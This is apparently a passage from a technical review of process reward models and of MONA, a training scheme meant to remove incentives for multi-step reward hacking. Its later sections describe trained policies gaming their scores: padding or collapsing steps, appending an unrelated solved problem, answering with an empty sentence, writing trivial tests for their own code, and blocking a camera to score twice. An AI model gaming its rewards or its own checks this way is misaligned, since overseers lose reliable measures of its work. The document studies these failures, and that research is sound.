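The symbol $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The hard label is 1 if at least one attempt succeeds and 0 otherwise. If three of eight attempts succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1.

Wang and colleagues labelled about 440,000 solutions this way and trained their process reward models on the hard labels. DeepSeek, a 67-billion-parameter model, got 47.0% of MATH problems right when the process reward model chose among 256 solutions to each problem, and 45.3% when an outcome reward model chose.

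They also trained policies with a PRM, which gave a reward at the end of each step. The table shows the results for a smaller model, Mistral-7B, which wrote one solution per problem.

| Training | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 77.9% | 28.6% |
| Rewards from an ORM | 81.8% | 31.3% |
| Rewards from the step model | 84.1% | 33.0% |

Labelling a 12-line solution this way takes 96 completions. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes how OmegaPRM reduces this number with a binary search for the first mistake. OmegaPRM samples completions from the middle of a wrong solution. If some succeed, it searches the second half. If none do, it searches the first half. A 12-line solution needs at most four tests of eight completions each, or 32 in total.

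### What each kind of label gets wrong

Zhang and colleagues at Qwen compared three sources of labels by training a PRM on each. They trained two of the PRMs on the same 860,000 solutions, one with Monte Carlo labels and the other with labels from a language model that judged every step. They trained the third on PRM800K.

The researchers tested selection among eight solutions on seven problem sets. They also used ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first mistake in a solution or recognise that there is none. The last two columns below give the ProcessBench results for olympiad-level problems.

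| Source of labels | Right answers after selection | Mistakes located | Faultless solutions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 12.7% | 41.3% |
| Language-model judge | 65.3% | 24.7% | 97.1% |
| People (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 35.7% | 87.3% |

The three models rank in the opposite order on selection and on finding mistakes. Their differences in selection are small, and taking the most common answer scored 66.2%, higher than all three. Selection scores also depend only on final answers, so a PRM gets full credit for choosing a solution that reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

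Labels from different sources have different errors. Monte Carlo labels are too low for correct steps in hard problems and too high for false steps from which the model recovers. For example, the model has a 0.1% chance of succeeding from the opening line of the trigonometry solution, so that line would get a hard label of 0 more than 99% of the time. The PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels rejected most error-free olympiad solutions and still missed most mistakes. The PRM trained on the judge's labels accepted nearly all error-free solutions but missed three quarters of the mistakes.

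Human labels gave the best results at finding mistakes, with less than a third as many training examples, but the PRM trained on them located only about a third of the mistakes in solutions to olympiad problems. PRM800K's solutions also came from a different generator, and Lightman's team had picked them to fool a PRM, so some of the advantage may come from the solutions rather than the labels.

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the Monte Carlo labels and the judge agreed on where the first mistake was. This left about 40% of the data. A PRM trained on this smaller set found mistakes about as well as one trained on all of the judge's labels. Their final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on data filtered the same way, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for the PRM trained on PRM800K. This score combines both of the rates above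 across four sets of problems. In selection, the final PRM reached 67.6%, compared with 64.9% for the PRM trained on PRM800K and 66.2% for choosing the most common answer.

These results explain why developers now rely less on human labels. Monte Carlo labels are individually worse than human ones, but a developer can generate millions, discard the doubtful ones and still have more than people could write. The most informative human labels are now often those used to test the automatic ones.

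### People as checkers

Recent projects use people in this way, on a much smaller scale. In *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), a language model reasons in steps about how to write a test that exposes a bug in a program. Monte Carlo estimates supply the training labels. The researchers checked 450 step labels by hand and changed 46, or about 10%. Because they corrected existing labels instead of labeling the steps from scratch, they may have accepted some doubtful ones.

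*PRO-Step* (2026) covers a language model that searches for documents before it answers. Another language model, QwQ-32B, labels the first model's steps. The research team labelled 50 trajectories using the same criteria and agreed with 84% of QwQ-32B's labels.

A separate check in *PRO-Step* compared the labels with those of a more advanced language model. Agreement (kappa) was 0.82 for steps that gave an answer, 0.52 for searches and 0.12 for reasoning steps, which had to provide "new useful information". Reasoning steps made up only 10% of this check, so the last figure is uncertain. But it fits the difficulty described in *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), that it is often unclear whether a single action by an agent was correct. Unlike a line of algebra, which is right or wrong, a search may be unhelpful but still have been sensible to try.

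### Scoring an agent that uses a computer

In *SeekJudge*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a reward for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. These agents may take hundreds of steps, and a fixed rule for checking success stops working when an application or website changes, so a language model judges the run instead.

The language model first writes a short text timeline of what each action hit and how the screen changed. It then reads the timeline and can ask up to eight rounds of questions about individual screenshots. Finally, it rates the whole trajectory on seven scales, such as progress and redundancy, and a small statistical model turns these ratings into a trajectory score $S^{\text{traj}}$. The language model also puts each step into one of nine classes, three of them harmful. People decided how many points each class is worth.

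For a trajectory with $N$ steps, the reward is

$$R = S^{\text{traj}} + \frac{2}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} S^{\text{step}}_k$$

where $S^{\text{step}}_k$ is the score for step $k$. The step scores enter as a mean, so a longer run earns nothing extra for its length. If every step scored 0.5, the second term would be 1 for a run of 10 steps and for a run of 40. With a sum in place of the mean, it would be 10 and 40.

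Even with averaging, an agent can raise its reward by adding easy steps. If ten steps average 0.5 and the agent adds ten easy ones that score 0.9, the mean rises to 0.7 and the reward increases by 0.4. The trajectory score's redundancy rating may counteract this.

The training algorithm, GRPO, compares several attempts at the same task and gives every step in an attempt the same advantage. The reward therefore has the same drawback as a single trajectory score, and Wan and colleagues call it the weak form of a process reward.

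The experiments used policies trained from two language models in three kinds of software. On new tasks, agents trained with SeekJudge succeeded 29.8% of the time on average, compared with 26.5% for agents trained with the original rules. The difference is about 2.9 times its standard error. This comparison tests the whole reward, so it doesn't show how much the step scores contributed.

Training for the 9-billion-parameter SeekJudge model used few human labels. A person labelled about 20 trajectories, which helped the researchers tune the instructions for larger language models. Those models then labelled trajectories for 10,905 tasks, and SeekJudge learned from those labels.

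People did much more of the labelling for CUAStepBench, the test set that accompanies SeekJudge. It covers 278 tasks in 177 applications, and people marked each of 5,634 executed steps as correct or not. Wan and colleagues compare it with two earlier collections for computer-use agents, one with labels for 346 key actions and the other for 738 proposed actions that no agent had carried out. All three are much smaller than PRM800K.

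About 500 of the 5,634 steps were errors. The SeekJudge model found 33% of them, and fewer than half of the steps it flagged were real errors. A version that used larger language models found 43% of the errors. SeekJudge may do better on ordinary tasks, because the researchers chose tasks whose outcome was hard to judge.

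## How trained models exploit step scores

Suppose a solution has five steps, one of them wrong. If its score is the share of correct steps, it gets 0.8. A policy can raise that score by fixing the mistake, but it can also split or pad the correct steps until there are nine of them. The score is then 0.9, even though the mistake is still there and the answer is no better.

If $e$ of $n$ steps are wrong, the share of correct steps is $1 - e/n$, so every extra correct step raises it. This matters most in training, where the policy produces many variations and each update makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Other aggregation rules remove the incentive to add unnecessary steps but create other incentives.

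In all the experiments below, models, not people, gave the scores during training. Some of the failures come from the arithmetic and would also happen with perfect human labels. Others depend on mistakes that a person would notice at once.

### More steps around the same mistake

Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025), in *ScalePRM*, trained process reward models (PRMs) without human labels or known answers. A language model, Qwen3-32B, checked each solution 16 times, and a majority vote decided whether each step was labelled correct. The researchers labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the votes, and their labels matched the majority vote on 89% of them. Their most useful PRM writes a short explanation before it judges each step and ends with a verdict on the whole solution.

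This PRM then supplied the reward for a 7-billion-parameter policy that generated 16 solutions to each problem. The researchers tried four ways of turning the PRM's outputs into a training signal. In the table, $y$ is 1 if the PRM's final verdict is "correct" and 0 otherwise, and $k$ of the solution's $n$ steps are correct.

| Training signal | Role of the step judgements | How the policy exploited it |
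|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | None directly, since the reward is $y$ | Added a second, solved problem |
| Verdict and step mean | The reward is $0.6y + 0.4k/n$ | Wrote more steps |
| Selective advantage | A step keeps the solution's advantage only if its own label fits | Wrote more steps |
| Divided step rewards | Each step earns $+1/n$ or $-1/n$ | Wrote one long step |

Under the second rule, padding the five-step solution to ten steps raises its reward from 0.32 to 0.36 if the verdict is negative. That looks too small to matter next to the 0.6 for a positive verdict. But GRPO, the training algorithm, subtracts the mean reward $\mu$ of all the solutions to the same problem and divides by the rewards' standard deviation $\sigma$:

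$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Suppose all 16 solutions to a hard problem get a negative verdict, and the eight padded ones get a reward of 0.36 while the others get 0.32. The mean is 0.34 and the standard deviation is 0.02, so the padded solutions have an advantage of +1 and the others −1. The advantages would be the same if half the solutions were right, with a reward of 1, and half were wrong, with a reward of 0. Padding on a problem the policy can't solve is therefore reinforced as much as a correct answer on a problem it solves half the time.

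The training reward and the number of steps both rose steadily under this rule. In one example, the policy solved a problem in 19 steps early in training and in 39 steps later, spreading simple additions over several lines. Of the four signals, this one led to the lowest test accuracy.

Selective advantage was meant to credit individual steps more fairly. Only the correct steps get the positive advantage when a solution does better than average, and only the incorrect steps get the negative advantage when it does worse. All other steps get zero. Without step penalties, the policy again wrote longer and longer solutions, which the PRM had trouble judging, and it marked few steps as incorrect. A failed solution whose steps are all marked correct gets no negative advantage, so little was penalised.

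A penalty for each step limits padding, but its size matters. Suppose the reward for a solution with one mistake and a negative verdict is

$$0.4\left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) - pn$$

where $p$ is the penalty. The reward is highest at $n = \sqrt{0.4/p}$, which is 10 steps for $p = 0.004$ and 20 steps for $p = 0.001$. The penalty therefore stops the padding at some point, but that point depends on $p$ and not on how many steps the problem needs. For a flawless solution, fewer steps are always better.

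Despite its weakness, selective advantage did best of the four signals Rahman and colleagues compared on three sets of test problems. It reached 44.0%, against 41.1% for the verdict alone, so the step labels seem to have added useful information.

More accurate labels wouldn't have prevented the padding, because the added steps were mostly correct and a careful person would have marked them correct. Defining the labels differently could help. Annotators for PRM800K called a step neutral if it was correct but made no progress. If the five-step solution gains five neutral steps and the program counts them as failures, its score drops from 0.8 to 0.4. This would discourage empty steps, but it would be less effective against splitting a calculation into small steps that each make a little progress.

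### A whole solution in one step

With the fourth signal in the table, the policy learned to put its entire solution into a single step, even though this signal seems to solve the problem of length. Each correct step earns $1/n$, so a flawless solution earns 1 in total whether it has one step or ten.

This happens because the program pools the steps from all 16 solutions, subtracts the mean reward from each step's reward and divides by the standard deviation. Each step then gets the sum of these adjusted rewards from that step to the end of its solution. Suppose there are only two solutions, both flawless.

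| | One-step solution | Ten-step solution |
|---|---|---|
| Reward per step | 1 | 0.1 |
| Difference from the mean of all 11 steps (0.18) | +0.82 | −0.08 |
| Adjusted reward per step | +3.2 | −0.32 |
| Sum at the first step | +3.2 | −3.2 |

The long solution is penalised because each of its correct steps earns less than the average step. The step signal had a weight of 0.2 and the verdict 0.8, but when all solutions to a problem get the same verdict, only the step signal distinguishes them.

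The PRM still tried to divide the single step into parts and usually marked the first part as correct, so the policy kept getting a positive signal. Rahman and colleagues report that this collapse, like the padding, happens without step penalties. To prevent the collapse, a penalty would have to apply to solutions with too few steps. Another possible remedy is to compare the solutions' totals, which are both 1 in this example, before crediting individual steps.

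### A second problem after the answer

A reward based only on the final verdict gives the policy no direct incentive to change the number of steps. But this reward works only if the PRM judges the right text. In early runs, the policy attempted the assigned problem and then added an unrelated problem that it could solve. The PRM judged the second problem and returned a positive verdict.

With both kinds of PRM, the training reward reached its maximum within 50 to 100 steps. An outcome reward model seemed to work until about step 400 and then failed suddenly. In each case, accuracy on the test problems fell almost to zero. A developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going very well.

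The fix was to give a solution a reward of 0 unless it contained exactly one marked answer and one boxed result, with nothing after the answer. A program can check these format rules exactly, so the policy can't get around them by exploiting a mistake in the PRM's judgement. A human annotator would have noticed the second problem immediately, so this failure is specific to a model that scores alone.

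The verdict-only reward worked well with the format rules in place. The table shows how many problems the policy solved on the first attempt, averaged over six test sets.

| Source of the reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.5% |
| Known correct answers | 43.9% |
| PRM that labels steps without explanations | 44.1% |
| PRM that explains each label | 47.4% |

Surprisingly, rewards from a fallible model worked better than rewards based on the correct answers. One possible reason is that checking answers also rewards solutions that get there by bad reasoning, while the PRM checks the steps before it scores the solution. The explanations seem to matter, since the PRM that only labelled steps did about as well as the known answers.

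Some of the lead comes from very few problems. Two of the six sets are from the AIME, a difficult American high-school competition with 30 problems a year, and the best policy solved one more problem than its rival in each. But the gap was slightly larger, about 45.2% against 41.4%, when the researchers averaged 16 attempts at every problem. A control with random rewards brought no improvement, so the gains didn't come from the training procedure alone.

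The researchers also tried using a majority vote directly as the reward, counting the most common answer among the 16 solutions as correct. At first, this worked about as well as training on known answers, but after 150 steps the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. The policy's answers couldn't affect the votes that produced the PRM's training labels, because those votes took place before the policy's training began.

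### High scores for failed solutions

Format rules can't help if the PRM overrates ordinary-looking solutions. Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Reward Under Attack* by training a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with a PRM's score as its only reward. The problems came from the 2024 AIME.

In the first of two runs, the score came from the PRM Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-1.5B. It estimates the chance of success after each step, so the researchers used the last step's score as the score for the whole solution. During training, the average score rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy stayed near zero, peaking at 3–4%.

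To find out what the PRM's scores depended on, the researchers had the trained policy solve problems from the 2025 AIME, which it hadn't seen in training. They then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics.

| Solutions | Average score from the PRM |
|---|---|
| From the policy before training | 0.246 |
| From the trained policy, reworded | 0.472 |
| From the trained policy, in its own words | 0.641 |

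Training had raised the score by 0.395. Rewording removed 0.169 of that, or 43%, which Tiwari and colleagues attribute to style. Rewording usually lowers scores by less. In a separate test on ordinary solutions, it lowered the scores from a larger Skywork PRM by only 0.02 on average.

The remaining 57% persisted after the wording was changed, but it doesn't necessarily reflect better reasoning. Accuracy on the training problems had hardly improved, so much of the 57% probably came from incorrect mathematical content that the PRM scored highly.

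The researchers recommend several remedies that they didn't test in the training runs, including training PRMs on examples designed to fool them and combining step scores with a check of the final answer. An answer check would have removed the reward for failed solutions, but it would have given almost no guidance to a policy that fails almost every time. They also suggest testing a PRM in a full training run before relying on it, since tests on ordinary solutions can miss weaknesses that emerge when a policy is trained to maximise the score.

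The difficulty of the problems limits what the result shows. The small policy could rarely raise its score by finding a correct solution, so it could gain little except by exploiting the PRM's mistakes. It also trained on only one year's competition. The larger policy in Rahman's experiments trained on 17,000 problems and did improve with a PRM's reward, provided the format rules were in place.

### A perfect minimum for an empty sentence

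The second run used Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, which looks for the first wrong step. A solution's score was therefore the minimum of its step scores. This rule makes padding useless, because an extra step can never raise the minimum:

$$\min(r_1,\dots,r_n,r_{n+1}) \le \min(r_1,\dots,r_n)$$

The same inequality means that each additional claim adds a risk of error, so a solution that makes no mathematical claims avoids that risk entirely. If each line has a 90% chance of being correct, only about 35% of ten-line solutions are free of mistakes.

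Within the first 100 training steps, the policy began answering every problem with only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The PRM gave this the highest possible score of 1, and accuracy fell to 0%.

Format rules like those in Rahman's experiments would have been a simple remedy, although Tiwari and colleagues didn't try them. They would have given the sentence a reward of 0 because it contains no answer. The policy might then have learned to write a bare guess, but there would at least have been a claim for the PRM to score.

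The run doesn't show that taking the minimum caused the problem, because the two PRMs also differ in size and in what they were trained to predict. A PRM that detects only mistakes might also have overrated the empty sentence under the mean or the product, because all three rules give the same score when there is only one step.

Tiwari and colleagues don't report whose labels trained either PRM, so we can't tell from their experiments whether a PRM trained on human labels would have been harder to exploit. An annotator following the PRM800K instructions would probably have called the opening sentence neutral. That label might not prevent the collapse, because the sentence could still get a high score if the program counts neutral steps as positive, as Lightman's team did for their best result.

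### More inspection and fewer finished edits

Step scores can be kept separate rather than combined into one number. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (Zhao, Cao and Hu, 2026) gives each turn of an agent's work its own score in addition to a shared score for the result. The agent is a 9-billion-parameter language model that edits film trailers. It chooses, orders and trims shots, or finishes the sound and transitions of an existing cut, a task called Fine Cut.

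A language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scores the turns instead of a person. It reads the record of the agent's work and gives each turn −1, 0 or +1. For example, new information relevant to the task earns +1, and routine file operations earn 0. The program averages three such judgements. The score for the finished edit comes from comparisons with the real trailer, from a different language model, or from both, depending on the task.

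For turn $t$ of attempt $i$, the advantage is

$$A_{i,t} = A_i^{\text{out}} + \lambda\,\frac{r_{i,t} - \mu_t}{\sigma_t}$$

The first term depends on the finished edit and is the same for every turn. In the second term, $r_{i,t}$ is the turn's own score, and $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores at the same turn number in other attempts at the task. The program adds a tiny constant to $\sigma_t$ to avoid dividing by zero. The weight $\lambda$ was 0.5.

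Early in training, this encouraged the agent to look at the footage more carefully. After about 30 of the 50 updates, the turn scores continued to rise while the scores for the finished edits fell. The agent kept calling tools and gathering evidence, and often reached a limit on its work before delivering anything.

Zhao and colleagues then trained another agent in which the weight stayed at 0.5 for 20 updates and fell to zero over the next ten. At update $u$ in that period, it was

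$$\lambda = 0.5\left(1 - \frac{u-20}{10}\right)^3$$

Half of the way through, at update 25, only 0.0625 remained. From update 30, the agent learned from the finished edits alone.

| Training | Fine Cut score | Score over all tasks | Tool calls per attempt | Attempts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.152 | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Finished edits only | 0.201 | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores with a fixed weight | 0.239 | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
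| Turn scores, phased out | 0.293 | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

Phasing out the turn scores helped mainly on Fine Cut, by far the longest task for the untrained agent. The average on the other three types of task was 0.568, compared with 0.559 without turn scores. That small lead came entirely from putting shots in order, since the scores for choosing and trimming shots were slightly lower.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that Fine Cut was different because its attempts mixed good turns with many bad ones. Gemini rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns on Fine Cut as good and 36% as bad, compared with 43–55% good and 9–12% bad on the other tasks. A shared score reinforces or discourages all the turns in an attempt together, so it is least accurate when an attempt contains both good and bad turns.

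Each turn's score affects only that turn's advantage, much as in TAMER, so the overuse of tools isn't a positive circuit like the corridor agent's. But every update makes high-scoring kinds of turns more likely, including when the agent should stop and deliver its work. The judge's rules may also have left a gap, because they counted repetition against the agent only if it ran the same command with the same result on three consecutive turns, which an agent could avoid by varying its commands slightly.

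A person scoring the same turns might have started giving further inspection lower scores as the limit approached. The experiment can't show whether people would do this, and a model trained on their earlier scores wouldn't do it unless those scores included such cases.

Zhao and colleagues chose when to phase out the turn scores after watching the fixed-weight run go wrong. On a new task, a developer would need a similar trial run or a reliable score for finished work to know when to phase them out. The reported scores average four attempts at each of 81 test tasks, but all four attempts used the same trained agent. They therefore don't show how much the results would vary between training runs, and a difference of 0.009 could easily be chance.

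### Repeating a point that people made

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives human judgement a more direct role. The policy is a judge, a language model that reads two replies to a request, writes a critique and picks the better reply. If the reward depends only on the pick, the policy can guess and be right half the time. Even when Gemini 2.5 Pro picked correctly, 26% of its critiques were flawed.

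The researchers therefore used critiques written by people. Another language model, gpt-5-mini, extracts the main points from the human critique and from the policy's, and measures how well they match. There are three natural ways to express the match:

- **Recall:** the share of the human's points that the policy also made.
- **Precision:** the share of the policy's points that the human also made.
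- **F1:** a combination of the two, $\dfrac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$.

The first attempt rewarded recall, and the policy learned to write very many criticisms. If a person made two points, a critique that lists ten criticisms, including those two, has a recall of 1 even though the other eight are irrelevant. Its precision is 0.2, so its F1 is 0.33. Switching to F1 removed the incentive to write such lists.

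In longer training runs, the policy exploited F1 too. It repeated identical criticisms, its critiques became excessively long, and its reward for matching people's points rose while the accuracy of its picks fell. Wang and colleagues don't explain how repetition raised the score, but the padding arithmetic from the beginning of this section may explain it. Suppose the policy makes two points, and one of them matches one of the human's two. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If it states the matching point nine times and gpt-5-mini counts every copy, precision rises to 0.9 and F1 to 0.64. That increase would earn the policy the extra reward, which the researchers gave only when F1 was above 0.5.

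Wang and colleagues responded by changing the instructions for gpt-5-mini, which now had to check first whether the critique repeated the same arguments. They also limited when a good match could earn anything:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is invalid} \\ 0 & \text{if the pick is wrong} \\ 1 + \lambda R_{\text{process}} & \text{if the pick is right} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_{\text{process}}$ is 1 for a good enough match and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is at most 1. A policy can't make up for a wrong pick by writing a critique that resembles a person's. In mathematics, the same condition would have removed the reward for padding a wrong solution, because the step mean would count only if the answer was right.

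On seven test sets, a policy trained with this reward picked the better reply 63.4% of the time on average. (The paper gives an average of 64.8%, which doesn't match its figures for the individual sets.) The average was 62.8% when matching critiques also earned a reward after wrong picks, and 61.6% without any reward for critiques. The benefit was modest but appeared on all seven sets.

These experiments are the closest of the four to training on human scores, but the connection is indirect. People wrote critiques of replies rather than scoring the policy's steps, and each match covers a whole critique. The policy exploited gpt-5-mini's comparison, not an error in what people had written. When the researchers checked 49 critiques by hand, gpt-5-mini's F1 scores led to the right verdict for 42.

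Only about 36,000 of the 164,000 training examples had human critiques. For the rest, Wang and colleagues trained another model to predict the reward. When they left this model unchanged, it gradually became less accurate as the policy's critiques changed, as happened with the score model in Christiano's Pong test. Updating it throughout training kept it accurate.

The updates required no new human work, because gpt-5-mini could compare each new critique with the one a person had already written. A human score for a step is harder to reuse because it applies only to the step that the person saw. When the policy starts to write different steps, someone has to judge those too.

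## Whether scoring steps makes an agent safer

Despite these failures, some researchers regard step scores as a safety measure, because the scores could remove an agent's reason to plan an exploit over several steps. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls such an exploit multi-step reward hacking. It needs at least two steps, and no step would earn the high return without the others. For example, an agent might disable a sensor and later collect a reward that the sensor would have blocked.

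The safety argument rests on three claims:

1. A judge can recognise a good step before anyone knows its outcome.
2. An agent that learns only from the score of its present step gains nothing by preparing a later exploit.
3. The judge's foresight can replace the agent's own long-term optimisation, so the agent still does useful work.

If all three are true, the judge can prevent an exploit without detecting it. She sees no use in disabling the sensor, so she gives that step a low score, and the reward it makes possible later never counts in its favour.

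### From approval to process supervision

Paul Christiano proposed approval-directed agents in 2014. His essay *Approval directed agents* starts from the worry that if machines as smart as people pursue their own objectives, those objectives may shape the future as much as ours do. In *Abstract approval-direction*, he suggests that an agent instead pick the action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". A goal-directed agent would pick the action with the best outcome by its own measure.

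Stuhlmüller and Byun of the research organisation Ought argued in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022) that developers should divide long tasks into short ones that people understand, and supervise the reasoning in each. An AI business adviser trained on outcomes would learn to make decisions that look good in hindsight, such as those followed by high returns, whereas one trained on process would imitate decisions that look good to a supervisor before the results are known, after she has examined them with the help of other AI tools.

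Stuhlmüller and Byun give two reasons to score an agent's steps rather than its results. Some results arrive too late to learn from, such as those of a forecast for the next thirty years. Scoring only steps also leaves the agent no outcome measure to game. They point out that engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and deployment plan, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. But they concede that training a whole system on its results will almost always do better on any single measure, and that this approach had already beaten the alternatives in computer vision and language processing.

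In *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision*, released with PRM800K, OpenAI also claimed several alignment advantages for process supervision. But for the safety argument to hold, the developer has to both score every step and stop later rewards from influencing earlier steps. Otherwise, an agent that maximizes the sum of its scores can still accept a low score now to reach higher ones later.

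### What MONA changes

Farquhar and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, combined these two requirements in MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". An ordinary reinforcement learning agent chooses the action with the highest expected return, so later rewards count towards the present step. A MONA agent maximises only what it receives for the present step itself:

$$\pi(s_t) = \arg\max_a \bigl( r^I(s_t,a) + r^A(s_t,a) \bigr)$$

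Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r^A$ is the approval, the judge's estimate of how much the step improves the agent's prospects. Apart from the approval term, this is the same as setting $\gamma = 0$, which also kept Knox and Stone's agents out of loops. TAMER uses human scores in much the same way. MONA also requires the judge to base her approval on what she expects to happen, not on what did happen.

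The researchers use a diagram of what influences what to prove which incentives an agent has. An agent has an incentive to control something if the agent's action can affect its reward through that thing. An ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, the immediate reward and the approval. The MONA agent therefore has no incentive to set up a later exploit, but it does have one to mislead the judge about the present step.

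Replacing the agent's planning with the judge's foresight also has some theoretical support. If the approval equals the value of the next state under an expert's policy, the MONA agent performs at least as well as the expert, and if it equals the optimal value, the agent acts optimally. But performance here means return from the original reward, which the designer may not trust, and the judge would have to know these values exactly.

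### Writing easy tests

In the main experiment, a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, first wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of tests it passed, minus 0.002 for each character of code. The rating of the tests counted a tenth as much as the reward for the program.

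This lets the agent influence its own evaluation. Suppose it can write thorough tests, of which its program will pass seven, or ten easy tests, all of which its program will pass. Both sets are valid and correct. Without the length penalty and with $\gamma = 1$, the test-writing step gets the following credit.

| Tests | Weighted rating of the tests | Reward for the program | Credit under ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
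|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Easy | 0.1 | 1 | 1.1 | 0.1 |

Farquhar and colleagues trained ten agents with each method on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agents were writing trivial tests. One agent, asked to sort a list, wrote the same test ten times with a list already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. Calling the sort function would have taken eight more characters and lowered its reward by 0.016. Later in training, the ordinary agents wrote programs that always returned the same value.

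The MONA agents earned less training reward, but their programs did better on thorough tests the researchers set aside. Both methods used the same ratings and rewards, and both sets of agents tried writing easy tests during training. The difference must therefore come from whether the reward for the program also counted as reward for writing the tests.

The table also shows that the judge contributed little. MONA gave the agent no reason to prefer either easy or thorough tests. The model apparently wrote reasonable tests at first and had no incentive to stop. A model that started with poor tests might have kept writing them, because the judge ignored coverage. The starting point was also unusual. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a "bad programmer".

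### Blocking the camera

A second test used a small grid, called Camera Dropbox, in which the agent should push one box into a hole. It gets +1 for each box and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with a box and then score twice. An attempt lasts at most 50 steps, so the step penalties total at most 0.5, and blocking the camera to score a second +1 always earns more reward.

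Here the approval came from a program that had access to the value of each state for an agent behaving as intended. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the data Farquhar's team released.

| Training | Blocked the camera and scored twice | Pushed in one box as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |

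In another run, Farquhar and colleagues started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to stop. This is good evidence that the method changes the agent's incentives and doesn't only keep it from discovering the exploit.

The researchers also let the agent look further ahead. When approval was noisy, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it blocked the camera if the horizon was too long. There was usually a safe range of horizons in between, which was wider if blocking the camera took more boxes. A designer with a real task wouldn't know how many steps the shortest exploit takes, so she would have to guess where the safe range ends.

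Heath's work is the closest to a replication, but it provides little independent confirmation. He reran a simpler version of the experiment, and the rates in the table come from the original team's runs. His new experiments replaced the exact approval with a learned one. One model predicted how likely a step was to belong to the intended behaviour, another predicted how likely it was to belong to the exploit, and the approval was the difference between the two predictions.

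The best agent trained this way never blocked the camera, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. It had trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and Heath points out that an agent that fails at everything can't exploit the reward. Most of his results come from a single run per setting. One of his models also learned from examples of the exploit, so someone had to recognise it beforehand, which loses MONA's main advantage that the judge doesn't need to recognise the exploit.

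### If the score depends on the outcome

A third experiment shows why the judge must not look at results. A language model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it using only the summary. In the invented data, the applicant's nationality predicted the right decision every time and cash flow predicted it 70% of the time, but the designers wanted the agent to ignore nationality. A right decision earned +1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average reward without using nationality was $0.7 - 0.3 = 0.4$.

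MONA agents reached about that level, while ordinary agents exceeded it by letting nationality influence the summary. Farquhar and colleagues then changed the approval so that each summary was scored by the result of a decision that a separate, fixed model made from it. The agent still optimised one step at a time, but nationality influenced the decisions again because the score for the present step now reflected the later reward.

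Many process reward models are trained on step labels that depend on final answers, such as Math-Shepherd's. Farquhar and colleagues explicitly exclude such scores from MONA. A process reward model trained on them may be useful for mathematics, where a right answer is hard to fake, but it doesn't provide the protection described in the safety argument.

The researchers list six ways to produce approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

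| How the judge arrives at the score | What the agent could exploit |
|---|---|
| Predicts how she would finish the task herself | Her mistakes about the present step |
| Predicts how useful the step will be if the agent continues | Her mistakes about the present step, including what it makes possible |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Plans that the predictor foresees but she doesn't understand |
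| Finishes the task herself and scores the result | Steps that lead her to complete an exploit unknowingly |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Anything that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real world | Everything that ordinary training allows |

They expect the second method to be the best choice in many cases, because evaluating a plan is easier than coming up with one. They based the order mostly on reasoning about incentives. The loan experiment tested one case, similar to the fourth method, and nobody has yet compared all six on a realistic task.

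### Ratings before and after the consequences

The ban on outcomes would matter little if judges could predict them well. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives evidence that judges often can't. Evaluators rated a language model's advice after seeing a simulation of what happened next. Across three consultancy tasks, models trained on these ratings were significantly more useful to people than models trained on immediate ratings, and users remained satisfied.

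Suppose an assistant recommends a laptop and confidently promises that it will run the customer's software. An immediate rating rewards the promise, while a rating after the purchase depends on whether the software runs. If the customer could have predicted whether it would run, seeing the result before rating would have added nothing.

This is a serious problem for the claim that a judge can recognise a good step in advance, though its extent is unclear. The experiments covered advice to users, who often ask because they don't know the answer. A specialist with time to investigate might predict much better. Liang and colleagues also note that a simple simulation may not be enough for processes with many stages, where multi-step exploits matter most.

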